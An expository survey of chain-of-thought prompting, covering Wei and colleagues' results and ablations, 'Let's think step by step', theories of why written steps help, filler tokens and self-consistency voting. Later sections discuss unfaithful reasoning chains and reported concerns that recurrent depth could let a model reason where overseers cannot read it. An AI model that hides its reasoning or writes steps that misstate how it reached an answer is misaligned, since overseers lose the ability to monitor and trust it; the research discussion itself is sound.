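Wei and colleagues at Google wrote eight exemplars by hand, each with a question, a few short sentences of working and a final sentence giving the answer. They did not tune the wording, and they put the same eight exemplars before every problem in six sets of arithmetic word problems. For comparison, they ran the same models on the same problems with exemplars that gave answers without working. To account for order effects, they shuffled the exemplars five times and averaged the scores.

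The first version of the paper, from January 2022, reported that LaMDA's score rose from 6.3% to 14.8% on GSM8K and from 7.6% to 45.0% on MultiArith. The usually quoted figure comes from a later version, which added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, or from about 236 to about 750 of the test's 1,319 problems. The best previous result was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on thousands of solved problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers.

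The gain depended heavily on the model. The table shows GSM8K scores in per cent from the later version, whose LaMDA figures differ slightly from those in the January version.

| Model | Weights | Answers only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
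| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Every model with fewer than 10 billion weights did slightly worse on GSM8K when it wrote out steps. The small models produced fluent sentences that did not follow from one another, or repeated themselves and never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues wrote that chain of thought starts to help at around 100 billion weights, but their later results do not show such a sharp threshold. With chain of thought, PaLM with 62 billion weights tripled its score on GSM8K and went from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith. Even the 8-billion version rose from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith.

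The models in the table differ in training as well as size. In January 2022, the team had tried the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3 and found results comparable with LaMDA's, which would be around 15% on GSM8K. The 46.9% in the table is for text-davinci-002, a later GPT-3 with more training. If that comparison with LaMDA holds for GSM8K in particular, further training roughly tripled the score a model of that size could reach with the same method.

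Step-by-step prompting helped little on problems that need only one step. PaLM scored 94.1% on a set of single-operation problems whether or not it wrote out its steps. Outside arithmetic, the results were mixed. PaLM improved from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, while text-davinci-002 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of common-sense questions.

The researchers read a sample of LaMDA's GSM8K solutions. Of 50 solutions with correct answers, 49 also had correct reasoning. In the exception, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA worked out that each group has 12 penguins and gave 12 as the number left, without subtracting the two groups from 36. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were nearly right, with a calculation slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step, and the rest had more serious errors.

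They then looked at 45 errors by the 62-billion-weight PaLM and found that the largest PaLM got many of those problems right. One problem was how many 6-inch pieces Tracy can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. The written steps show that the smaller model went wrong on the units, which the answer alone would not have shown.

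To test how much the result depended on the exemplars, two co-authors wrote their own working for the same eight questions. LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with these, compared with the published 14.3% with the originals. It scored between 12.6% and 12.7% with working that contractors had written for GSM8K's training problems, and 11.1% with working in a deliberately terse style. All of these beat the 6.5% it scored when the exemplars gave only answers.

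On other tasks, the results depended more on who wrote the working. In one, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it, and LaMDA's score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on the writer. In another, the model had to reverse a list of five items. Two authors tried their best but could not write a chain of thought that made this work, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. They were specialists with a general idea of why steps should help, but they could not work out from it which steps to write for this task.

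### Taking the method apart

Wei and colleagues tested three of their guesses about where the gain came from with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see whether it still works. All three ablations used the largest LaMDA model. The scores, again in per cent, are from the first version of the paper.

| What the exemplars showed | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
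| Answer only | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 45.0 | 14.8 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Answer, then chain of thought | 7.6 | 5.9 |

Exemplars with only the equation did not help at all on these two sets, which suggests that the sentences did more than lead to an equation. On ASDiv, a collection of easier problems, equations alone gave nearly the whole benefit. LaMDA scored 40.1% with bare answers, 45.9% with equations and 46.6% with full working. The sentences seem to matter when it is hard to get from the story to the equation.

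The dots tested whether extra passes through the model help regardless of what the tokens are. The researchers had LaMDA write as many dots as there were characters in the equation for the problem, and it scored about the same as when it gave only the answer. This rules out the simplest version of the idea, that any delay before the answer is useful. Other versions remain open, because an equation is much shorter than a full solution, so the dots gave the model far less extra computation than sixty words of working would have. LaMDA also had no training in how to use the dots.

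In the last experiment, the exemplars gave the answer first and the reasoning after it, too late to affect the answer. The score did not go up, even though the prompt still contained eight correct worked solutions. This suggests that the exemplars' role was not simply to remind the model of what it knew about arithmetic. The result was even clearer on a task where the model had to join the last letters of a person's two names. LaMDA solved 77.5% of these problems with the reasoning first and none with the reasoning last.

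The ablations showed that the model has to write something meaningful before it gives the answer. Researchers can use this finding without knowing how the model's layers process the words, and later explanations had to account for it. The finding also conflicted with the simplest version of an expectation held by Wei and colleagues, who had listed extra computation first among the method's attractions.

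### A phrase in place of the exemplars

In May 2022, four months after the first version of Wei and colleagues' paper, Kojima and colleagues showed that the worked examples were not necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. Their software then combined the question, the phrase and the reasoning into a second prompt ending with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number the model produced.

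The second prompt makes the answer easy for a program to extract, as the exemplars did in Wei and colleagues' method. Their eight exemplars all ended with the same wording, which the model copied, so a program could pick out the number. Without exemplars, a solution may end in any way or trail off.

Both teams tested text-davinci-002, so their methods can be compared on the same model. On MultiArith, eight examples with bare answers gave 33.8%, the phrase alone gave 78.7%, and eight examples with working gave 91.7%. The figures for GSM8K were 15.6%, 40.7% and 46.9%. The phrase has only five words and contains no arithmetic, yet it far outperformed the examples without working and came within about six points of those with working on GSM8K. The hand-written solutions therefore helped mostly by prompting the model to write out steps, rather than by showing it how to do them.

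Kojima and colleagues' list of sixteen phrases also included these, shown with their MultiArith scores in per cent. The score with no phrase was 17.7.

| Phrase | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
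| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

The second phrase comes from Reynolds and McDonell, who had published it fifteen months earlier without a score. It raised this model's score by more than 50 points, though they had used a different model.

The phrases that invite reasoning all raised the score, while the irrelevant and misleading ones barely changed it or lowered it. That split is easy to guess from the meaning of the words, but the order among the useful phrases is not, and the best of them scored 33 points higher than the worst. The score for the phrase that asks for an incorrect answer is hard to interpret, because a low score could mean that the model followed the instruction or that it ignored the first half of it.

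Picking the best of sixteen phrases on one test will slightly inflate the winner's score. But that can't explain much of the result, because the same phrase also nearly quadrupled the score on GSM8K, a different and harder set of problems.

Other researchers soon extended the basic method. Least-to-most prompting, from Zhou and colleagues (2022), has the model split a problem into simpler questions and answer them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. Tree of thoughts, from Yao and colleagues (2023), has the model generate several possible next steps, evaluate how promising each one is, and go back to try another branch when one fails.

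### Who was first, and twenty months

Wei and colleagues say they were the first to show that prompting alone can draw reasoning out of large off-the-shelf models. Gwern describes their work as one of several rediscoveries, coming after AI Dungeon players and the open research group EleutherAI.

Gwern is right about who noticed the effect first, by about a year and a half. The earlier discovery was easy to trace, since Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell, who name Robertson and KaryoKleptid and describe what they did. But Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell for a different point, that models are sensitive to the wording of prompts.

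Wei and colleagues have a much better claim than the players to having established the effect. The players had picked out striking examples, but they had no fixed set of problems, no fixed prompt, and no record of how the same model did on the same problems without the steps. Nobody could tell from their posts whether the effect was 2 points or 40, whether smaller models showed it, or whether the wise wolf character contributed to it. Wei and colleagues answered the first two questions, and they answered most of the third by getting the effect without a character. Their claim is somewhat weaker because Nye and colleagues had already put scratchpads into prompts for a narrower range of tasks.

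Not all of the early evidence was anecdotal. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2020 piece by Brockman whose title gives a score of 69% on development questions for WiC, a word-meaning task on which Brown and colleagues had reported 49.4% for GPT-3 with exemplars, no better than chance. The title attributes the 69% to "agent and agent clarification", which sounds like the sort of dialogue the players used. One number in a title is weak evidence, but unlike a screenshot, it can be compared with Brown and colleagues' result.

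Brown and colleagues' paper on GPT-3 is dated 28 May 2020, and the first version of Wei and colleagues' paper is dated 28 January 2022, exactly twenty months later. KaryoKleptid's posts came 50 days after the GPT-3 paper. For the eighteen months or so between those posts and Wei and colleagues' paper, a method that could multiply a model's score on word problems was publicly known on a few forums, but no one had published a proper test of it on such problems.

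A lack of suitable models or test problems does not explain the wait, since both were available by 2020. Wei and colleagues' exemplars worked about as well on the original GPT-3 as on LaMDA, so anyone with access to GPT-3 could have had the gain since 2020. GSM8K appeared only in October 2021, but MultiArith was years older and showed a larger effect. The experiment needed eight worked examples and a few hundred questions.

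Habit is a more likely cause. Researchers who wanted a model to reason in steps were used to training it to do so, and few of them would have looked for methods on a 4chan board about video games. The gap was also somewhat shorter than it looks from publication dates, since Wei and colleagues must have started well before their paper came out.

Knowledge of GPT-3's internals did not speed up the discovery. Someone could have predicted the effect of step-by-step prompting in May 2020, using only public facts about GPT-3's design, by arguing that a model with a fixed number of layers needs written steps for long calculations. Instead, AI Dungeon players found it first, while trying to get a character in a story to do arithmetic.

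## Later explanations of why writing out steps helps

Researchers found that writing out steps helps models before anyone had explained in detail why. Reynolds and McDonell suggested a reason in early 2021, but most fuller explanations came in 2023 or later. The simplest of these can be followed with only school arithmetic.

### Errors that multiply

*NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern's article on practice as of 2023, gives a toy model. Suppose a problem takes *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *P*, and one mistake makes every later step wrong. The chance of a right answer is then *P*ⁿ. For five steps, that is 59% if *P* is 90%, and 95% if *P* is 99%. A modest improvement in each step therefore makes a right answer much more likely. Gwern guesses that getting the same improvement from a bigger model alone might take more than ten times the scale.

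The formula also suggests why small models gain nothing from writing out steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve 3% of five-step problems, which is roughly what the smallest models in Wei and colleagues' table scored on GSM8K.

But the formula does not explain why a step should become more reliable when the model writes it down. On its own, it even implies that longer solutions are less reliable, since every extra step is another chance to fail. Gwern speculates that the model uses its own output as working memory. He adds that people rarely show their working in ordinary text, so a model that imitates such text will answer directly unless prompted to do otherwise.

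### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Between 2023 and 2024, theorists turned the idea about memory into theorems. They treated the transformer, the type of network behind these models, as a circuit of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each gate needs the output of the one before. The class TC⁰ contains every problem that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, provided that the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A MAJORITY gate turns on when at least half of its inputs are on.

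Tracking shuffled cups is an example of a problem that is hard for such a circuit. Someone rearranges five cups a hundred times, the input lists every rearrangement, and the model has to say where one cup ends up. A model that writes steps can note the arrangement after each move. Each note takes little depth because it depends only on the last note and the next move. A model that answers at once has to combine the moves inside its layers. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for a hundred moves and ten for a thousand. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed. Most specialists believe that no method can handle lists of every length with a fixed number of layers, but nobody has proved it, and the theorems assume it.

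Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a result of this kind for two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations. They used remainders on division by a prime, so that a fixed vocabulary covers all the numbers. For any fixed number of layers, and a width that grows as any fixed power of the input's length, there is some length at which no transformer can evaluate every expression correctly in one pass. If the transformer may write out its working, five layers and a fixed width are enough at any length, although the weights may have to differ from one length to another. They explain the difference by "effective depth", meaning that the chain of dependent operations grows with the length of the written solution.

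The amount of writing matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked what a transformer gains as its steps increase with the length *n* of the input:

- If the number of steps grows like log *n*, about 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens, it gains little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem where so few steps would help.
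- If the steps grow in proportion to *n*, it can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and remembers which of a fixed set of states it is in. The cup game is a task of this type.
- If the steps grow like *n*², it can work out whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links.
- If the steps may grow as any fixed power of *n*, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

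The positive results depend on an idealised transformer, in which each attention head divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects and one normalising step differs slightly from the usual design.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made a more realistic assumption about rounding by limiting each number in the network to a fixed number of digits. Without written steps, such a transformer cannot even tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of 1s. With *T* steps, it can reproduce any circuit of *T* gates. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate, and the transformer looks it up when computing later gates that depend on it.

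Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on several tasks, including a version of the cup game. Without written steps, accuracy on the cup game was mostly about 20%, the same as picking one of five positions at random. With steps, the transformers solved it well. Training on written steps also gives a network more correct answers to learn from, which could account for the difference. To check this, they trained other networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without reading those predictions back in, and these networks did not solve the cup game.

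This account also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that a row of dots didn't help. A dot is fed back into the model's first layer like any other token, but it carries no intermediate result. Li and colleagues pointed this out two years later.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers that answer without writing out steps inside TC⁰, a limited class of problems.

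The theorems do little to explain the early gains, though. They concern inputs that grow without limit, while the problem about Megan's candy takes two operations and a GSM8K problem takes at most eight. A model with a hundred layers has ample room for eight operations, so the theorems don't rule out GPT-3 answering such problems in one pass. Its failure must have had more to do with what it had learned to do in one pass during training.

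Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on expressions with only four to six operators and on three other tasks, giving one group full solutions and another just the answers. Three-layer networks learned to write nearly perfect solutions, some about 500 tokens long. Networks that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with more layers. Written solutions were thus easier to learn as well as easier to compute. The networks trained on solutions stayed above 95% accuracy even when 30% of those solutions lacked a step and had a wrong token.

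Feng and colleagues note that their theory does not explain how a phrase in the prompt leads a model to write out steps, or why the benefit grows with model size.

### Facts that rarely appear together

Written steps might also help, independently of depth, by letting a model connect facts that rarely appear together in its training text. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of asking what the climate is like in France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages discuss France and the climate of Paris together. A model may therefore have learned both facts without learning a direct link between France and its capital's climate. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use the two facts it knows.

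In symbols, a model that knows *A* and wants *C* can go through *B*:

P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) × P(*B* | *A*)

The sum runs over the possible values of *B*. Suppose *B* is true 90% of the time when *A* is, and *C* is true 80% of the time when *B* is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Then the probability of *C* given *A* is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. A model that has never seen *A* and *C* together can't have learned this figure directly. In the experiments, such models tended to use the overall frequency of *C* instead.

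To test the idea, Prystawski and colleagues built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. For each world, they drew a million samples and trained a small version of GPT-2 on them from scratch. In some runs, each sample showed a cluster of variables that influenced one another. In others, the clusters did not match the real influences, or each sample showed nearly all the variables. The researchers kept certain pairs of variables from ever appearing in the same sample, then asked the model to predict one variable in a pair from the other.

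Intermediate steps improved the predictions only when the training samples showed variables next to the ones that influenced them. When models trained on such samples chose their own steps, 70% of their chains included enough variables to carry the full influence of the first variable to the last, compared with 34% when the samples grouped the wrong variables together. Steps through irrelevant variables did not help. When two variables had appeared together in training, the model predicted one from the other almost perfectly without any steps.

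This account can explain why a model with more layers than a problem requires still does better when it writes out steps. However, the evidence comes from worlds far simpler than language, and Prystawski and colleagues think the account applies mainly to prompts without exemplars, such as "Let's think step by step".

### Bad working in the exemplars

If exemplars teach a model how to reason, exemplars with bad reasoning should make its answers worse. Wang, Min and colleagues tested this on text-davinci-002 in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022). In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct working adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The researchers replaced it with working that finds that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. They rewrote the other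 exemplars similarly.

They also tried exemplars with the working in scrambled order, and exemplars whose working had numbers and sentences unrelated to the question. The table shows scores on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that require linking two facts. (Bamboogle scores measure overlap with the correct answer.)

| Working in the exemplars | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
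|---|---|---|
| None, answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Scrambled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that prompts with invalid reasoning in their worked examples kept more than 80 to 90% of the performance of prompts with valid reasoning, under various measures. They kept about 73% of the gain over answer-only prompts on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle. With invalid examples, the model solved 62 GSM8K problems that it missed with valid ones, and missed 134 that it solved with valid ones. When it reached a right answer after reading invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always sound.

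The model seems to have learned from the exemplars to write steps, in order, about the things in the question. It did not copy their logic, and seems to have supplied the reasoning from its training. This is close to what Min and colleagues found with random labels, and it fits Kojima and colleagues' success without exemplars. The experiment does not rule out the explanations based on depth and on training text, since the model still wrote useful intermediate results of its own.

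Wang and colleagues also mention that the original GPT-3 gained little from chain of thought in a preliminary test. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wei and colleagues' report on the same model, since the gain they found on GSM8K with LaMDA was also small. But the result makes it less certain how much of the gain a user could have gotten in 2020 on problems this hard.

Some writers go further and conclude that the model never reasons. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues from theory that a request for steps acts as a constraint that pushes the model to imitate the form of reasoning found in its training text. That would explain why the exemplars' relevance and order matter more than their logic. But the model's own steps were usually logical, and a good enough imitation of arithmetic gives correct sums. The two views differ in their predictions only for problems unlike anything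 in the training text, where a model that only imitates should fail.

### Which tasks benefit

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) surveyed the literature and ran new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. It found that writing out steps produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, models were almost as accurate when they answered immediately as when they wrote out steps, unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

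This supports the explanations based on compounding errors and limited depth. An equals sign usually means the model must carry out several operations, each on the result of the one before. The paper found that much of the gain came from carrying out such operations more accurately, and that a dedicated symbolic calculation program did even better.

The result fits less well with the account of Prystawski and colleagues, which predicts gains wherever a question joins distant facts, mathematical or not. Bamboogle's questions do this, and the score on them more than doubled. Perhaps most questions in the standard tests ask for a fact that the training text states directly, or for a judgement that no chain of facts would settle. The evidence cannot separate these possibilities.

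### Dots that help after all

Other researchers later tried filler text on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 and, like Wei and colleagues, found no benefit. But when the filler is a row of dots, each dot adds a position in the text where the model's layers can do some work on the question. This work happens in parallel, so the dots don't add sequential steps, but they might help with a problem that splits into many independent checks.

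Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used problems of that kind in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. In one, the model gets a list of short strings of digits and has to determine whether any three add up to a multiple of ten in every column. In the list 15, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. A list of twelve strings has 66 pairs. With enough dots, the model can use each dot to check one pair for a third string that completes it.

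A small transformer with 34 million weights solved this task perfectly with dots and reached 94% on a related task. Without dots it failed, even with five times as much training on the first task. The dots worked only when the researchers mixed the dotted training examples with written solutions that checked every pair in a fixed order. When the written solutions were more like a person's, with each step depending on the result of the last, the network did not learn to use the dots.

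Pfau and colleagues thought that language models of their time were unlikely to benefit from filler tokens, but warned against assuming the same of larger models, some of which have since benefited. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested the public-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using five examples that contained filler. On a task that required finding a word and then a letter's position, adding dots or a run of counting raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%. On sums whose two numbers the model had to recall as facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to process what it has already read.

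These gains are small compared with the thirty points that text-davinci-002 gained on GSM8K by writing out real steps, but they show that a model can compute something useful while writing text that contains none of that computation.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

When a model produces its answer, its layers have access to the question as well as the written steps, so it may work out the answer from the question alone. The steps may then have had no effect. Wei and colleagues judged the reasoning in nearly all of LaMDA's correct solutions to be sound, but this shows only that the steps would justify the answer, not that the model relied on them. Such reliance is called faithfulness, and testing it means changing or deleting the steps to see whether the answer changes.

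In 2023, Turpin and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues both found that models' answers often did not follow faithfully from their written steps, according to Pfau and colleagues. Turpin's group also found that written reasoning tends to drift towards biases that a model already has or that the prompt has introduced, according to *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024).

The doubt remains with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought without being asked. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 experiment by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, on leading reasoning models with public weights. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the models' answers to benchmark mathematics questions, and cutting half of the steps barely lowered the scores. In another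 2025 study, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model that the group trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote an invalid chain and then a correct solution.

Kambhampati compares the written steps to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words matter less than what they help one recall. He thinks the model retrieves something like a solution from its training, and that writing the steps makes it more likely to retrieve the right one.

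Not everyone accepts that such findings apply to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that related negative results from Apple researchers reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Outsiders cannot easily check how faithful the newest models' chains of thought are, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw text.

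The results on faithfulness are compatible with the theorems, even if half the steps in a chain make no difference to the answer. The theorems only require a model to write intermediate results when a problem is too long for one pass. On an easier problem, the model can reach the answer inside its layers and write the working anyway. Half of a chain may also be repetition and checking, which a model could leave out without losing any result it needs. The theorems also don't require the intermediate results to be in plain English, so a model could store them in a form that means something else to a human reader, or nothing.

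### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

If serial computation is the bottleneck, a developer could add more of it inside the network and rely less on written tokens. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses "recurrent depth", in which the network sends data through some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. TechCrunch's account of that report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), describes Astra's use of the technique as limited.

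The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a stack of four layers. In an ordinary pass, data go through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the network sends the output of layer 3 back to layer 2 twice, the path becomes 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The data then get eight layers of processing from a network with four layers of weights. The loop carries a list of thousands of numbers, which nobody can read the way they would read a written step.

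Little is publicly known about Astra's design. The technique's name and the claim that Astra uses it come from the press. Astral Codex Ten quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as putting the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but OpenAI did not disclose how many layers GPT-4 had, so Astra's depth can't be calculated from this remark. There is no published comparison of Astra with and without the loop, so the size of any gain is unknown.

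Taken at face value, a factor of two is a modest change. A network that loops a fixed number of times still has a fixed depth, so the limits that Feng and colleagues proved would still apply to each token. They would no longer apply if the number of loops could grow with the problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, fears a progression of that kind, in which the model eventually does almost all its reasoning where no one can read it. In response to such concerns, Pachocki said that preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought is a core goal of OpenAI's research.

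### Which came first, the explanation or the gain

Every developed explanation of why step-by-step prompting helps came after the gain itself. Gwern writes that nobody predicted the effect. The theorems on depth and the experiments on training text date from 2023 and 2024, when the method was already widely used.

Research on filler is the best example of theory coming before the experimental result. Pfau and colleagues reasoned from the theory of circuits that dots should help on problems that divide into parallel checks, then built such problems and confirmed it. They also argued that language models could benefit from filler if they saw the right kind of demonstrations. Two years later, filler raised the scores of large models by up to nine points, though this took only five exemplars containing filler and no special training. Filler is much less useful for improving a model than "Let's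 think step by step".

Recurrent depth may turn out to be a more important case. Anyone who believes that depth between tokens limits a model would naturally try looping the layers. But the press reports do not show whether OpenAI's engineers got the idea from the theory or from experiments, and researchers had known for years that deeper networks tend to do better.

Very little of this is mechanistic understanding. Wang and colleagues' results are behavioural, as are those on which tasks benefit. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, which the theorists choose by hand, but not that GPT-3 or PaLM has such weights. Prystawski and colleagues trained their own networks and measured their predictions, but did not trace which parts of the networks produced them. *Navigate through Enigmatic Labyrinth* (2023), a survey of the field, concluded that no one had yet clearly explained the mechanism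 behind chain of thought. The later theorems and filler experiments narrowed down what written steps can contribute, but did not identify which parts of text-davinci-002 made it write out its working in response to "Let's think step by step".

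## Self-consistency, or voting over sampled answers

Wei and colleagues had the model write one chain of thought per question, taking the top-scoring token at every step. Two months after the first version of their paper, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tried sampling many chains and taking a vote over their answers. With the same model, PaLM, and the same exemplars, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, or about 236 more problems solved.

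### The method

1. Put the chain-of-thought exemplars in front of the question, as before.
2. Sample *m* solutions at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution and ignore the working.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

The method returns the most common answer among the sampled solutions, which is the *a* that maximises Σ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*). Here *a*ᵢ is the answer from solution *i*, and 1(…) is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

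In one GSM8K problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Both solutions count as votes for 25, although they share hardly any steps.

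The vote approximates a sum over everything the model might have written:

P(*a* | question) = Σ P(*r*, *a* | question)

Here *r* runs over all possible reasoning paths. A path with a probability of 5% makes up about 5% of the samples, so an answer's share of the votes estimates its total probability. Suppose the most likely path for Henry's problem has a probability of 20% and ends in 40, while six other paths have 10% each and end in 25. Greedy decoding will tend to follow the 20% path and answer 40, even though a sampled path is three times as likely to end in 25.

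### When the majority is right

Take a question with two possible answers and five independent samples, each right with probability *p*. The vote is right if at least three samples are:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

At *p* = 60%, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right 68% of the time. At *p* = 40%, it is right only 32% of the time. Voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely to be chosen, and more votes strengthen this effect. With 41 votes, the result is right about 90% of the time at *p* = 60% and about 10% at *p* = 40%.

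Because most arithmetic problems allow many wrong answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, 40 samples will contain about twelve votes for the right answer and about three for each wrong one. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) show in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the right answer if it is more probable than any single wrong one, and on a wrong answer if some wrong one is more probable.

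Voting over a model's answers relies on an assumption about how its errors are distributed. Wang and colleagues made the assumption explicit, hypothesising that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

### What the experiments found

They tested four language models, with GPT-3 in two versions that OpenAI had trained further on code. They took 40 samples per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and averaged the scores over ten runs. The table shows three of the test sets. Each pair gives the score for one greedy answer, then the score for the vote. ARC-Challenge is a set of hard school science questions.

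| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion weights) | 4.1 / 7.3 | 10.7 / 15.0 | 42.9 / 49.5 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 / 27.7 | 51.8 / 75.7 | 55.1 / 59.8 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6 / 23.4 | 59.5 / 82.7 | 43.1 / 53.7 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1 / 78.0 | 96.2 / 100.0 | 83.6 / 87.5 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 / 74.4 | 94.7 / 99.3 | 85.2 / 88.7 |

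(LaMDA's single-answer score on GSM8K is about three points higher than the one Wei and colleagues published.)

Voting raised nearly every score. The exceptions were tasks the model could not do at all. UL2, for example, scored 0.0 at joining the last letters of four names, both with a single answer and with a vote over 40 samples. With the prompt "Let's think step by step" and no exemplars, voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 69.2%. Voting also made up for bad exemplars. Replacing the numbers in the exemplars' working with random ones lowered LaMDA's greedy score from 17.1% to 14.9%, but a vote over 40 samples with the same altered prompt reached 23.4%.

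Writing out steps made PaLM worse at some language tasks. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 85.8% when it answered directly and 81.0% with a chain of thought. Voting over 40 sampled chains of thought raised the score to 88.4%. Comparing that with the 85.8% slightly favors chain of thought, because the direct score used only one answer per question.

Wang and colleagues also compared voting with other ways of using extra computation, including beam search, which keeps several partial texts, extends each and retains those with the highest total probability. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2's accuracy fell from 23.6% with one beam to 16.1% with ten. Voting over ten sampled solutions scored 25.3%. Voting over the ten beams scored lower, at 21.2%, probably because beams tend to be near copies of one another.

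Lu and colleagues had found that the order of exemplars in a prompt affects a model's performance, which suggested another way to get varied answers. The self-consistency researchers shuffled LaMDA's exemplars 40 times, took one greedy answer per order and chose the most common answer. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for voting over 40 answers sampled from one prompt.

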